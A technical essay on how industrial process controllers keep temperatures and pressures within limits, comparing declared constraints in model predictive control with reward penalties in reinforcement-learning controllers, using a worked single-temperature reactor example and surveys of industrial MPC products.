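# Explicit constraints versus reward penalties in learned industrial controllers

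## Limits in a process plant and in a learned controller

Refineries and chemical plants use automatic controllers that read temperatures, pressures, flows and compositions and adjust valves, heaters and pumps in response. While the plant makes product, the controller must keep it within limits, such as a maximum reactor temperature or a minimum tank level. Since the 1970s, the process industries have handled their harder control problems with model predictive control (MPC), in which engineers enter each limit as a number and a computer plans the next moves subject to those numbers. Newer controllers use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to improve a score. In these controllers, a limit is often represented only by a penalty that lowers the score. Whether such a penalty means the same thing as an explicit limit is disputed, and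 researchers have proposed several ways to restore explicit limits.

### What a controller sets and what it must keep in range

A controller's manipulated variables are the quantities it can set, such as a valve position or a heater's power. Its controlled variables are those it must hold at a target or inside a range, such as a temperature. The textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control* (Seborg and colleagues, 2011) adds disturbance variables, which affect the plant but which the controller cannot set, such as the composition of the incoming feed.

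Manipulated and controlled variables both have limits, but of different kinds. A valve cannot open beyond fully open, whatever the controller commands, whereas a temperature can exceed the limit somebody chose for it. Nearly all the difficulty comes from limits that can be exceeded.

### The layers of a plant

*A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) describes a hierarchy of plant controllers that act at different speeds. The basic loops at the bottom act about every second. Each is usually a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which corrects one measurement towards its target, the set-point, using the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. MPC sits above these loops, acts about every minute and coordinates many variables at once. Above MPC, one optimiser looks for the most economical operating point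 of each unit every hour, and another does the same for the whole plant every day.

Other layers alongside this hierarchy handle abnormal conditions. An alarm alerts a human operator, who may be able to correct the problem. If that fails, a safety instrumented system shuts the process down, which engineers call a trip. *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems* (2013), from the trade magazine Control, describes the simplest such system as a dedicated sensor, a logic unit and a dedicated shutdown valve. The system is idle for nearly all its life.

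A single temperature can have several limits. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, associates ordinary process control with the "normal operating limits" and trips with the "safe operating limits" beyond them. A normal operating limit bounds the range in which the plant should run. Crossing it may spoil product, wear out equipment or set off an alarm, but the plant keeps running. A trip limit is the value at which the safety instrumented system stops the plant, regardless of what the controller is doing.

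The gap between the alarm and the trip gives the operator room to act, but plants do not always leave enough. Foord reports in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing* that many alarms sound only just before the trip, too late for the operator to do much about the problem. At the Texas City refinery, by contrast, a high-level alarm on a column was set below the normal start-up level, so it could not distinguish an abnormal level from a normal one.

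A trip is a safe outcome, but Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, points out that it stops production and puts the plant through shutdown and start-up, the phases in which process-safety incidents concentrate. Alhazmi, an engineer at the chemical company SABIC, also measured how much the layer between the basic loops and the trip helps, using the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that has been a shared research problem since 1990. Its reactor trips at a pressure of 3,000 kPa or a temperature of 175 °C. With only the basic loops running, the plant tripped in 15 of 39 episodes. It tripped in none after the addition of two pieces of conventional control logic, one correcting compositions and the other cutting production as a limit came near. With a language model acting through a restricted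 set of commands in place of that logic, the plant also completed all 39 episodes without a trip.

### Why the profitable point sits on a limit

Limits matter mainly because plants generally make most of their money near the edges of the permitted range. Qin and Badgwell treat it as well known that the economic optimum of a process unit often lies where several constraints meet.

The Tennessee Eastman process is cheapest to run at five of its constraints. Larsson, Hestetun and colleagues (2001), in *Self-Optimizing Control of a Large-Scale Plant*, counted its degrees of freedom, the quantities an operator can still choose freely. Of the plant's 12 manipulated variables, two are used to hold liquid levels that have no effect on steady running, and two to meet the required product quality and production rate. Five of the remaining eight are used up by constraints at the cheapest operating point: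 two valves are fully closed, the agitator runs at full speed, and the reactor's liquid level is at its minimum and its pressure at its maximum. The valve and agitator constraints are easy to hold, but the pressure and level constraints can be violated. Alhazmi lists pressure as one of the two reactor measurements that trip the plant, so minimizing operating cost moves the reactor closer to a shutdown.

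No controller can hold a pressure exactly at its maximum, because disturbances make it vary. The operator has to set a lower target, and the distance between the target and the limit is called the back-off. If a column's pressure varies by 40 kPa either side of its target, the target must be 40 kPa below the limit. A better controller that halves this variation lets the operator raise the target by 20 kPa. The profit comes from raising the target, since steadier pressure is worth little in itself. Qin and Badgwell call this the basic economic case for industrial MPC and trace it to Richalet and colleagues, who published the first account of the technology in the 1970s.

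A clean record on limits means little unless we also know what the controller gave up to achieve it. In the episodes where the plant had tripped under the basic loops, neither Alhazmi's language model nor the conventional logic tripped it, so a table of violations alone would rank them equal. The language model held the average peak pressure to 2,774 kPa, against 2,797 kPa for the conventional logic, but it ran the reactant feed about 19% lower.

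### Two ways of arriving at a move

MPC relies on a model of the plant, typically a linear one that engineers fit to test data. At each step the controller predicts the plant's response, computes the sequence of moves that best meets a stated objective within stated limits, and applies only the first move. It repeats the calculation at the next step with fresh measurements. Shell Oil began using its own version in 1973. From vendors' reports, Qin and Badgwell counted more than 4,500 applications by the end of 1999, most of them in refineries and petrochemical plants. The quality of control depends on the model's accuracy, and Seborg and colleagues warn that inaccurate predictions can make control worse.

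Reinforcement learning does most of its optimising before the controller is put into use. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) explains the vocabulary with a toy process whose state consists of a temperature and a concentration. The action is what the controller sets, such as a high flow of coolant. The process then moves to a new state, partly by chance. At medium temperature, for example, high coolant flow lowers the temperature with probability 0.9 and leaves it unchanged with probability 0.1. After every step, the result is scored by a number called the reward. Bloor and colleagues, like most control engineers, instead write a cost to minimise, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, and it is now usually a neural network. Training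 adjusts the policy until the total reward, averaged over chance, is as high as the algorithm can get it.

Learning by trial and error involves many failed attempts, so most training takes place in a simulator. In *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019), an early example, the simulated plant came with 36 malfunctions, and the researchers chose one that changes the pressure of the ethylene feed. At each step the policy read seven sensor values from the affected section and returned the set-point for the PID loop that holds the vaporiser's pressure. The learned policy took the place that MPC would have had, one level above a basic loop. Like MPC, it needed a good model, because a simulator is a model and a policy can practise only on the disturbances its simulator contains. Some researchers therefore train first on an approximate model and then continue on the real process.

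The two methods differ in whether the finished controller stores the limit as a value that engineers can change. Suppose a plant manager wants to lower a temperature limit from 100 °C to 98 °C. With MPC, an engineer changes one entry, and the controller uses the new limit in its next plan. A policy trained with a penalty above 100 °C has no such entry, because the limit influenced the network's weights during training. Engineers must retrain the policy to change the limit, unless the designer made it one of the policy's inputs.

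### A reactor with one temperature

A very small example is enough to compare the methods by calculation. A reactor has one temperature, T, in degrees Celsius, and each minute it changes like this:

T(next minute) = T(now) + u + w

The heater move u can be any value between −2 and +2 °C. The disturbance w is drawn independently each minute from a uniform distribution between −1 and +1 °C. The controller reads T and chooses u before w occurs. In the terms above, T is both the controlled variable and the state, and u is both the manipulated variable and the action.

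The operating limit is 100 °C, and the vessel cannot physically exceed 150 °C. Each minute earns 1 pound for every degree above 90 °C, so a minute at 98 °C earns 8 pounds. Earnings keep rising past the limit, to 11 pounds a minute at 101 °C and 60 pounds at 150 °C. The earnings formula does not include the 100 °C limit, so the designer has to get it from another source. The two measures that matter are the average pounds earned per minute and the share of minutes above 100 °C, both taken over a run long enough that the starting temperature no longer affects them.

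The example is easy for every method because the equation is exact, the disturbance never exceeds 1 °C, and the heater's largest move is 2 °C. Real plants also have worn equipment, faulty sensors and disturbances that nobody designed for. Alhazmi lists all three among the causes of a plant leaving its design range.

### Two yardsticks

A boundary guarantee specifies which limits hold, under which disturbances and assumptions, and with what probability. For the reactor, a strong guarantee would be that T never exceeds 100 °C under any sequence of disturbances of up to 1 °C, provided the equation is right. Bloor and colleagues write the more general form as a chance constraint, which requires the state to stay in its permitted set at each step with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Setting δ to zero gives the strict version. Even with δ at 0.001 per minute, the reactor may spend an average of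 nearly a minute and a half above its limit each day, because a day has 1,440 minutes.

A limit on the expected total of violations over a run is weaker still, because it allows a long period of violations in one run if enough other runs have few. Much research on constrained reinforcement learning aims for this kind of guarantee, which Bloor and colleagues judge insufficient for most engineering systems.

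Limits are auditable if someone other than the designer can read the ones in force, see who changed them, and check whether the controller kept to them and why. Plants already work to this standard for alarms and protective systems. HSE expects operators to document and control their alarm settings, to authorise, record and review any override of a protective system, and to have a procedure that stops unauthorised modifications. HSE has only a short passage on learning systems that directly control a process, in which it tells operators to treat them as novel and assess the risks adequately.

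Whether people can read a controller's limits is separate from whether the controller keeps to them. An MPC with a poor model may display its limits in plain figures and still break them, while a policy with a sound proof that it stays within its limits may be unreadable to anyone but the people who trained it.

### Five positions

Researchers and engineers hold five broad positions on how a controller should keep its limits:

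- Declare the limits in an optimiser that runs with the plant, which is what industrial MPC does.
- Price them, by subtracting an amount from the reward whenever the plant crosses a limit in training.
- Constrain the training problem itself, so that the algorithm looks for the highest reward among policies whose expected violations stay under a stated threshold.
- Check every action at run time with a separate component that can block or alter it. Alhazmi's system does this to the language model's proposals, testing each against fixed limits and simulating the riskier ones before anything reaches the plant.
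- Keep MPC, limits and all, and learn only some of its parts. Zhang and Li, whose work Bloor and colleagues describe, used reinforcement learning to keep updating the parameters of an MPC's model as the plant changed, for instance as its catalyst lost activity.

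## Declaring limits inside the controller, as industrial MPC does

The optimal control theory of the 1960s generally left limits out. Its main result, the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller, uses a feedback rule that balances deviations from a target against control effort. Aerospace engineers adopted it, but Qin and Badgwell found that it had little effect on the process industries. Constraints come first among the reasons they cite, but they suspect that culture mattered more, because plant engineers had either never met the theory or thought it impractical. Nikolaou, in *Model Predictive Controllers*, credits MPC with meeting the need that other control algorithms left unmet. He thinks the energy crisis of 1973 must have helped by pushing refineries to run close to their limits.

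### The case for declaring a limit

The argument for writing limits into the optimiser is that a controller should store limits and prices separately, because they are different kinds of information. The product's price may change every week, but this does not change the temperature a vessel can withstand. In MPC the price goes into the objective and the temperature limit into the constraints, so engineers can revise one without touching the other. If the limit is hard, a plan that crosses it is unacceptable at any product price.

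Declaring limits inside the controller is more useful when the controller can predict. A PID loop reacts to errors, whereas an optimiser that predicts a plan will reach 101 °C in six minutes rejects the plan and computes another. Each calculation also uses the valves, instruments and limits in service at the time, so nobody has to prepare for each combination in advance. Qin and Badgwell list preventing limit violations as the first aim of an MPC controller, ahead of reaching the most profitable operating point. They counted thousands of installations, which suggests that plant owners found this kind of control worth paying for.

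### The calculation

Qin and Badgwell write down one optimisation problem that approximately covers all the products they surveyed. For a single input u and a single output y, the controller chooses the future moves that minimise the sum, over the predicted steps, of

a(y − y_target)² + r s² + b(u − u_target)² + c(Δu)²

while meeting these conditions at every step:

- y is the model's prediction from the current state and the planned moves
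- y_min − s ≤ y ≤ y_max + s, with s at least zero
- u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max
- Δu_min ≤ Δu ≤ Δu_max

Here Δu is the change in the input from one step to the next, so the last condition limits how fast a valve may move. The engineer chooses the weights a, r, b and c. The slack variable s measures how far the predicted output goes past its limit. The output limit is hard if s is fixed at zero and soft if s is free, with a penalty of r s². The input conditions contain no slack.

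The output terms cover a prediction horizon long enough for the plant to settle after the last planned move, and the input terms cover a shorter control horizon. With a linear model, the optimization problem is a quadratic program with a convex objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves reliably.

Most products first run a smaller optimisation to find the targets. It calculates where the plant should settle, given current disturbances and limits, without considering the path there. *Model-Predictive Control in Practice* (Badgwell and Qin, 2014) presents the basic algorithm as a sequence of three optimisation problems. The same operating limit can therefore appear in more than one calculation, and may be hard in one and soft in another.

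### What a declared limit does in the reactor

The reactor's controller predicts that the temperature in the next minute will be T + u, assuming the disturbance w is zero, its average. Earnings rise with temperature, so the best plan under a declared limit of 100 °C sets the prediction at exactly 100. This plan meets the limit, but the actual temperature is 100 + w. Since w is positive as often as it is negative, the reactor exceeds the limit in half of all minutes, by up to 1 °C. Earnings average 10 pounds a minute.

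To keep the temperature at or below 100 °C, engineers have to declare a limit of 99 °C. The temperature then stays between 98 and 100 °C, and earnings average 9 pounds a minute. This back-off of 1 °C costs a pound a minute, or about 526,000 pounds a year. Raising the declared limit to 99.02 °C earns only 2 pence a minute more, and the reactor is then above 100 °C in 1% of minutes. The gain is this small because the disturbance cuts off sharply at 1 °C. Where large disturbances are possible but rare, preventing the last fraction of a percent of minutes above the limit can be the most expensive part of the back-off.

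### From one quadratic program to ranked limits

Early MPC handled limits in ad hoc ways. IDCOM, the French system that Richalet and colleagues described in 1976, checked limits as its algorithm iterated. The first published version of Shell's method, dynamic matrix control (DMC), did not handle limits. In 1980 Prett and Gillette described a modified version for catalytic crackers. When a predicted input came close to its absolute limit, the program added an equation to the model that drove the input back.

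In 1983, Cutler, Morshedi and Haydel, also of Shell, replaced this patch with QDMC, a quadratic program that contained every input and output limit explicitly. In a later account, García and Morshedi described its use on a pyrolysis furnace, where it adjusted the fuel gas pressure at three burners to control the stream temperature at three places. They reported good results at Shell on problems with up to 12 inputs and 12 outputs. They wrote that QDMC was particularly profitable where an optimiser kept moving the plant from one set of limits to another.

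When all the limits are put into one problem, it may have no solution. Suppose an unusual disturbance takes the reactor to 102 °C. The heater can lower the temperature by at most 2 °C a minute, so the lowest predicted temperature after a minute is 100 °C, above the declared limit of 99 °C. A program with a hard limit then returns no move, even though full cooling is the obvious choice. Wu and Braatz (2024), in *An Execution-time-certified QP Algorithm for ℓ1 penalty-based Soft-constrained MPC*, point out that this leaves the plant running without feedback, as does an optimiser that finishes too late. Their algorithm softens the limits so that a solution always exists, and its number of iterations depends only on the size of the problem. For 100 limits and a tolerance of one in a million, their formula gives 333 iterations.

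Large plants run into conflicts between limits even without unusual disturbances. The largest application in Qin and Badgwell's survey, on an olefins plant, had 603 outputs and 283 inputs. A controller cannot control 603 outputs independently with 283 inputs, and it loses an input whenever a valve reaches the end of its travel. When too many outputs need correcting at once, the controller has to violate at least one limit.

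When soft limits conflict, their weights determine how far each one gives way. Qin and Badgwell find this unsatisfactory because every limit is violated a little, including those that matter most. The weights are also hard to choose, because they must put a degree of excess temperature, a percent of impurity, a sudden valve movement and a missed economic target on a single scale. Prett and García complained in 1988 that a single objective of this kind did not let designers express their actual requirements.

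Several companies therefore replaced some of the weighing with ranking. Setpoint's IDCOM-M, which Grosdidier, Froisy and Hammann described in 1988, allowed hard and soft limits and ranked the hard ones by priority. HIECON, a nearly identical controller from the French company Adersa, could drop low-priority limits when no plan met every limit. Both controllers dealt with the outputs first and used only the remaining freedom to move the inputs towards their economic targets.

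In a simulation of a catalytic cracker's regenerator, IDCOM-M lost the signal from an oxygen analyser. The two remaining temperatures responded to the inputs in almost the same way, so the program controlled only the flue gas temperature, which engineers had ranked higher. With this supervision switched off, the same failure led to erratic moves.

A ranking also avoids a hard computation. Nikolaou notes that finding the optimal set of limits to relax is NP-hard, so the computation can grow very quickly with the number of limits. Engineers who rank the limits make most of that choice in advance. Aspen Technology's DMC-plus, the successor to QDMC, optimises the highest-ranked outputs first in its steady-state calculation, then holds that result fixed while it handles the next rank.

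Gatzke and Doyle, in *Model Predictive Control of a Granulation System Using Soft Output Constraints*, gave each objective a yes-or-no variable that can be "yes" only if the plan meets that objective. Their optimiser first meets as many objectives as it can in order of rank, then as many others as possible, and only then reduces the ordinary tracking error. They suggest ranking safety first, long-term damage to equipment next and economics last. The optimiser must solve a mixed-integer program, a much harder kind of problem, at every sampling time.

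### Linear and quadratic penalties on slack

The reactor shows why the form of the slack penalty matters. Going s degrees past the limit earns s extra pounds a minute. A quadratic penalty subtracts r s², so the best choice is s = 1/(2r), and a weight of r = 5 puts the predicted temperature 0.1 °C above the limit. A larger weight shrinks the excess but never removes it, because the penalty on a small enough breach is always less than the extra earnings.

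A linear penalty adds the same amount for every degree over the limit, including the first. If the weight is above 1 pound per degree, no breach is worthwhile and the predicted temperature stays at 100 °C. If it is below 1, every extra degree is worthwhile, so the controller keeps heating until the vessel reaches its physical maximum of 150 °C.

The threshold of 1 is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, the amount the objective would improve if the limit were relaxed by one degree. Wu and Braatz give the general rule that if the problem with hard limits has a solution and the linear weight exceeds the largest multiplier, the softened problem has the same solution. Engineers call such a penalty exact. A quadratic penalty would need an infinite weight to give the same solution.

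The next table shows the predicted temperature and the share of minutes above 100 °C for each choice, first at the normal product price and then at double that price, when the multiplier rises to 2.

| Declared limit | Normal price | Double price |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, at 100 °C | 100 °C, 50% | 100 °C, 50% |
| Hard, at 99 °C | 99 °C, none | 99 °C, none |
| Soft at 100 °C, quadratic weight 5 | 100.1 °C, 55% | 100.2 °C, 60% |
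| Soft at 100 °C, linear weight 1.5 | 100 °C, 50% | climbs to 150 °C, 100% |
| Soft at 100 °C, linear weight 3 | 100 °C, 50% | 100 °C, 50% |

If the linear penalty's weight is large enough, the product price doesn't affect the solution whenever the limit can be met. If the weight is too small, the controller can abruptly start violating the limit when the price changes, and its behaviour at the normal price doesn't reveal this risk. A quadratic penalty allows a small violation at every price, but the violation never jumps suddenly. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) combines the two penalties, and the result is exact if the linear weight is large enough.

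Linear and quadratic penalties also differ when limits conflict. If two temperature limits conflict by 3 °C and one has twice the weight of the other, quadratic penalties split the violation, with 2 °C on the lower-weighted limit and 1 °C on the other. Linear penalties put all 3 °C on the lower-weighted limit. Qin and Badgwell's complaint that every soft limit is violated a little therefore applies to quadratic penalties. Wu and Braatz rely on this difference to protect the physical limits of valves, which their method also softens. They give those limits the largest weights so that the others are violated first.

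Nobody knows the multiplier in advance, since it changes with the plant's state and with prices. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, proposed calculating a sufficient weight from a series of linear programs. Wu and Braatz consider this method complicated and treat the weight as another tuning parameter.

A very large penalty weight can also cause problems. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* gives an example in which a large linear term may do harm. For quadratic slack penalties, *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) finds that a large weight can weaken the stability of existing designs. The same relationship between weights and shadow prices applies to a reward penalty, except that its weight takes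 effect during training.

### Making sure that a plan always exists

Slack variables help the controller cope when no plan meets the limits. Control theorists have also looked for conditions under which this cannot happen. They call a controller recursively feasible if, whenever a plan that meets the limits exists now, one will also exist at every later step.

Nikolaou sets out the standard proof. Suppose the current plan keeps within all the limits and ends with the plant at rest at its target. The controller applies the first move. One minute later, the rest of the plan still keeps within the limits, and adding a last step in which the plant stays where it is makes a complete new plan. The optimiser may find a better plan, but at least this one is available. The value being minimised is no higher for the new plan than for the old one, so it keeps falling and the plant settles at its target.

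The proof requires a condition on the last step of the plan. Without one, a plan for a tank could end with the level just under its maximum and the inflow still rising, and the level would exceed the maximum as soon as the horizon moved forward. The strictest condition requires the plan to end exactly at the target. A looser one requires it to end in a terminal set, a region around the target from which a simple known controller can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely.

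No refinery meets all the assumptions Nikolaou lists for the proof, which include a perfect model, no outside disturbances, complete measurement of the plant's state, and limits that do not change with time.

Robust tightening assumes that disturbances are bounded rather than absent. The controller plans against limits somewhat stricter than the real ones, with enough margin to cover the worst effect of the disturbances. In the reactor, disturbances could add up to 10 °C over ten minutes if nobody corrected them. A crude calculation would therefore plan for 90 °C at the tenth minute, a temperature at which the reactor earns nothing. But the controller reads the temperature every minute and cancels the last disturbance before the next one arrives, so 1 °C of tightening is enough at every step. Robust designs include this future correction in the calculation and tighten the limits only enough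 to cover what it cannot remove.

From any reactor temperature up to 100 °C, a cooling move of at most 1 °C is enough to bring the prediction to 99 °C or below. The heater allows cooling moves of up to 2 °C, so a feasible plan always exists and the reactor has the strong boundary guarantee described earlier.

### What the products actually enforced

Little of this theory had reached the plants when Qin and Badgwell questioned the vendors in 1999. None of the products made full use of the methods that ensure stability even with a perfect model. All of them treated input limits as hard, including limits on the rate of change. Some did so by crude means: Adersa's PFC computed its moves as if there were no limits and then clipped them to the permitted range. For outputs, the calculation of the moves looked like this:

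| Product | Vendor | Output limits |
|---|---|---|
| DMC-plus | Aspen Technology | approximated by a set-point at the limit |
| Aspen Target | Aspen Technology | soft, with an exact linear penalty |
| RMPCT | Honeywell | soft |
| SMOC | Shell Global Solutions | soft |
| Connoisseur | Invensys | soft, ranked |
| HIECON | Adersa | soft or hard, ranked |
| PFC | Adersa | soft or hard, ranked |
| MVC | Continental Controls | soft |
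| NOVA-NLC | DOT Products | soft or hard |
| Process Perfecter | Pavilion Technologies | soft |

Only three of the ten products offered hard output limits at this stage, and the survey does not report how many plants used them. Soft limits usually had a quadratic penalty, which always allows a small violation when crossing the limit is profitable. DMC-plus used a set-point at the limit in its move calculation instead of a true output limit, and sharply raised that set-point's weight when the output was about to cross.

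Vendors had good reason to avoid hard output limits, which can make a stable plant unstable as well as leave the optimiser without a solution. Nikolaou describes two examples of this instability that Zafiriou published in 1991. In one, the controller's model omits a delay of one and a half sampling periods, and a hard limit requires the output to lie between −1 and +1 at the next sample. The output returns to its target after a step disturbance of up to 1.70, but after one of 1.75 it oscillates more and more widely. Without the output limit, the same controller is stable for disturbances of any size. The delayed plant cannot respond in time to meet the limit at the next sample, so the controller overcorrects and the correction takes effect late.

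In the other example, the controller has a perfect model. The plant has an inverse response, so the output first moves the wrong way after each change of input. A hard limit on the output two samples ahead forces the controller to counter this initial movement with larger and larger moves. With a long prediction horizon and one planned move, deviations eventually grow by about 45% at every sample. Without the limit, the controller would have settled. Inverse responses are common enough in process plants that Qin and Badgwell warn users about this problem.

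### When the model is wrong

All these calculations limit the predicted output, so the real output can still break a limit if the prediction is wrong. Most products used a very simple correction. They subtracted the predicted value from the latest measurement and added the difference to all later predictions. If the model predicts 98 °C and the thermometer reads 99 °C, the whole forecast moves up by 1 °C.

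For stable processes, this bias correction removes lasting errors, even when the model is somewhat wrong. It responds slowly to disturbances that enter through the inputs. It also fails for integrating processes, such as the level in a tank, which drift whenever inflows and outflows are out of balance.

The reactor is an integrating process. Suppose a leaking steam valve, missing from the model, adds 0.5 °C every minute. The bias correction starts each forecast from the measured temperature but doesn't account for the half degree the leak will add over the next minute. With the limit tightened to 99 °C, the temperature now averages 99.5 °C and is above 100 °C in a quarter of all minutes, while the controller's prediction stays at 99 °C. In DMC-plus, engineers could attribute part of the prediction error to a steady drift like this one, but Qin and Badgwell report that the right share was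 hard to choose and that control was often poor when measurements were noisy.

In 1999, only Honeywell's RMPCT let engineers enter estimates of model error and used them to tune the controller automatically for the worst case. Other vendors simulated the controller with altered models and adjusted its tuning until it performed acceptably. Such tests cannot cover every case, because 40 limits that may each be active or inactive allow about a trillion combinations.

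Gatzke and Doyle adjusted soft limits by trial on a simulated granulation plant, which sprays liquid onto powder to form granules. The plant's delays differed from those in the controller's model. Soft limits on particle size did not prevent violations when set at the real limits, but setting them much tighter reduced the violations. They chose this margin by simulation, without a bound on the model's error.

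Later accounts of practice describe more progress in keeping models up to date than in allowing for their errors. Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou, in *MPC* (2009), still called linear MPC the technology of choice for process control with many variables and limits. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues reported in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (2015) that almost every MPC package estimated its model's uncertainty, but that the control algorithms made no explicit use of the estimates. An engineer with an uncertain model could make the controller less aggressive or discard the model. They wrote that the theory of robust MPC "remains largely unavailable to the practitioner", partly because it can require solving a much harder optimisation problem while the plant runs.

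The testing that produces the models had improved. At a Saudi Aramco refinery, software moved seven inputs of a catalytic reformer at once while the MPC stayed in control, and the test took about four days, much less than the original test. But plants change after the models are made. In a survey of Japanese users that Forbes and colleagues cite, 33% named dealing with deteriorating MPC performance as a major problem.

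### Controllers that switch off and operators who intervene

An MPC limit has effect only while the controller is running and its optimization problem includes that limit. Several products shut themselves down in some conditions. DMC-plus and RMPCT turned off at once if they lost a measurement that engineers had marked as critical. DMC-plus also turned off, with a warning, if a large disturbance left it unable to stop a drifting output such as a tank level. Qin and Badgwell observe that a soft condition would have kept the controller working on the problem. The products generally did not detect a sensor that drifted while its readings stayed plausible, so the controller kept running and enforced a temperature limit using false readings.

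In the products that Qin and Badgwell describe, the controller acts on an output only if an operator has enabled that output, and operators can also widen or narrow the range of an input. Widening the range may make an unsolvable problem solvable, but narrowing it can undo the guarantee that an output stays within its limit, even if nobody changes that limit. If an operator restricts the reactor's heater to moves of half a degree, a reading of 100 °C can be followed by 100.5 °C whatever the optimiser does, although the declared limit is still 99 °C. Nikolaou's proof assumes fixed limits, so it does not cover the minute in which somebody changes one.

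Operators can also switch the whole controller off. Forbes and colleagues report that some do so whenever they do not understand its moves, and may leave it off for the rest of the shift. In their example from a paper machine, two steam pressures control the sheet's moisture at two points. When one pressure reached its maximum, the MPC let the first moisture fall below its target to bring the second closer to its target. This trade-off was correct, but it looked like an overreaction to an operator used to separate control loops.

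Forbes and colleagues recommend showing operators the predicted path and marking the limits that keep an output from reaching its target. At Saudi Aramco, which ran more than 100 MPC controllers at 20 facilities, they saw clearly better use of MPC where operators had attended basic training and talked regularly with the engineers.

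## Putting a price on each limit in the reward

A soft limit in MPC already works as a penalty. Designers of learned controllers often treat every limit this way. They subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the controller crosses a limit during training, and rely on the algorithm to find a policy that would gain nothing by crossing it.

### Why designers use penalties

Penalties are attractive mainly because they are convenient. Every reinforcement learning algorithm maximises a reward, so a designer can add a penalty without changing the algorithm. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties in deep learning but accept that a penalty fits standard training software and adds almost no computation to a training step. Penalties can also work well. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, cite a benchmark in which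 penalty methods stayed within their limits and outperformed constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm built for constrained problems.

The finished policy also needs no plant model or optimiser at run time, because it computes each action in one pass through a network. *Hierarchical RL-MPC for Demand Response Scheduling* (Bloor, Del Rio Chanona and Tsay, 2025) mentions this advantage for air separation units, where large optimisation problems can take too long to solve in real time.

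Defenders of penalties can also point to MPC, since few of the products in Qin and Badgwell's survey offered hard output limits when calculating moves. If refineries have run for decades on controllers that can break limits and incur a penalty, using penalties is not by itself a reason to reject a controller.

### Four ways to charge for a violation

Proportional and squared penalties have the same form as the linear and quadratic slack penalties in MPC. A lump sum is the same for every minute above the limit, however large the excess. If the reactor is at 102 °C for a minute, 2 °C above the limit, a proportional penalty of 10 pounds per degree comes to 20 pounds, and a squared penalty with the same weight comes to 40. A lump-sum penalty of 60 pounds would be the same at 100.1 °C, 102 °C or 140 °C.

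Designers can also end the training episode at the first violation, so that the policy loses everything it would have earned afterwards. The size of this loss depends on the discount factor γ, by which training multiplies a reward for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reactor that earns 9 pounds a minute indefinitely is worth 9/(1 − 0.99) = 900 pounds, which the policy loses if the episode ends. This discourages violations only if the policy would earn a positive return by continuing. If the reward consists of running costs, ending the episode saves money, and the best policy may break a limit to stop. A policy trained this way also gets no practice at bringing the plant back below the limit.

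The air separation study shows what such a reward looks like for a real kind of plant. The unit distils very cold air to make nitrogen and uses a great deal of electricity, but it can store liquid nitrogen while electricity is cheap and draw on the store later. The reward for each 15-minute step is the electricity bill with a minus sign, less penalties for breaking these limits:

- impurity in the product of at most 1,500 parts per million
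- a temperature difference of 2 to 5 K in the combined reboiler and condenser
- tank contents between 864,000 and 3,456,000 mol
- a flow into the tank that is never negative
- tank contents of 1,728,000 mol at the end of the day

Missing the end-of-day target adds a squared penalty, which applies only late in the day, while breaking any other limit adds a penalty proportional to the violation. Each penalty is multiplied by a factor λ, which determines how strictly the policy holds the limits. Bloor and colleagues state every limit as a number but give no value for λ. The same symbol multiplies violations measured in parts per million, kelvins and moles. Unless the designer rescales these measurements, a shortage of one mole in a tank that holds millions adds the same penalty as an error of 1 K in a condenser whose permitted range is 3 K. And because the electricity price changes through the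 day, a fixed λ has to be large enough for the penalty to outweigh the savings available in the most expensive hour. The policy that set the valves directly kept the product pure but broke the lower temperature limit at hour 20.

### A penalty large enough to act as a limit

In one setting, mathematicians can say exactly when a penalty has the same effect as a limit. Massiani and colleagues consider a plant without random disturbances, in which the current state and the controller's action fully determine the next state. Certain states count as failures, and reaching one incurs a fixed penalty p. The safe set contains every state from which some sequence of actions avoids failure forever. From any state outside it, the plant eventually fails whatever the controller does.

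Their theorem states that there is a finite threshold p* such that, for any penalty p above p*, every policy that maximises the penalised reward avoids failure whenever it starts in the safe set, and collects as much reward as any safe policy can. This holds because a policy that stays in the safe set never incurs the penalty, so raising p leaves its total reward unchanged. A policy that leaves the set eventually incurs the penalty, so raising p lowers its total without limit, and for large enough p leaving yields less than staying.

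The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that a plant outside the safe set fails within some maximum number of steps, N. The threshold is then

p* = (A − B + d) / γᴺ

Here A is an upper bound on the reward a policy can earn between leaving the safe set and failing. B is the reward the best safe policy earns from the worst starting state in the safe set, and d corrects for the step on which the plant leaves the set. Dividing by γᴺ allows for delay, since a penalty that arrives N steps late counts for less. At γ = 0.9, a delay of 10 steps multiplies the required penalty by about 3, and one of 50 steps by 194. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest event that leads to failure. In a plant, that favours penalising a breach of the operating limit over waiting for the trip.

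The penalty needed depends as much on the rest of the reward as on the delay. In their simplified satellite model, failure means crashing or drifting out of radio range. If the satellite is rewarded only for reaching the intended orbit, any positive penalty is enough. If it gets a reward of 1 for being near the right distance, whatever its speed, the penalty has to be about 111, because it can collect this reward while moving too fast to be saved.

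Designers can rarely calculate p*, because they seldom know the safe set or the time to failure. The theorem also holds for any larger penalty, but a very large one can make training numerically unstable or discourage exploration. Massiani and colleagues expect the result to extend to plants with disturbances, provided that some policy can avoid failure under all of them. They leave open whether it holds for neural networks. The proof requires the penalty to lower the estimated value of unsafe states without affecting safe ones, but changing one of a network's estimates generally shifts others too.

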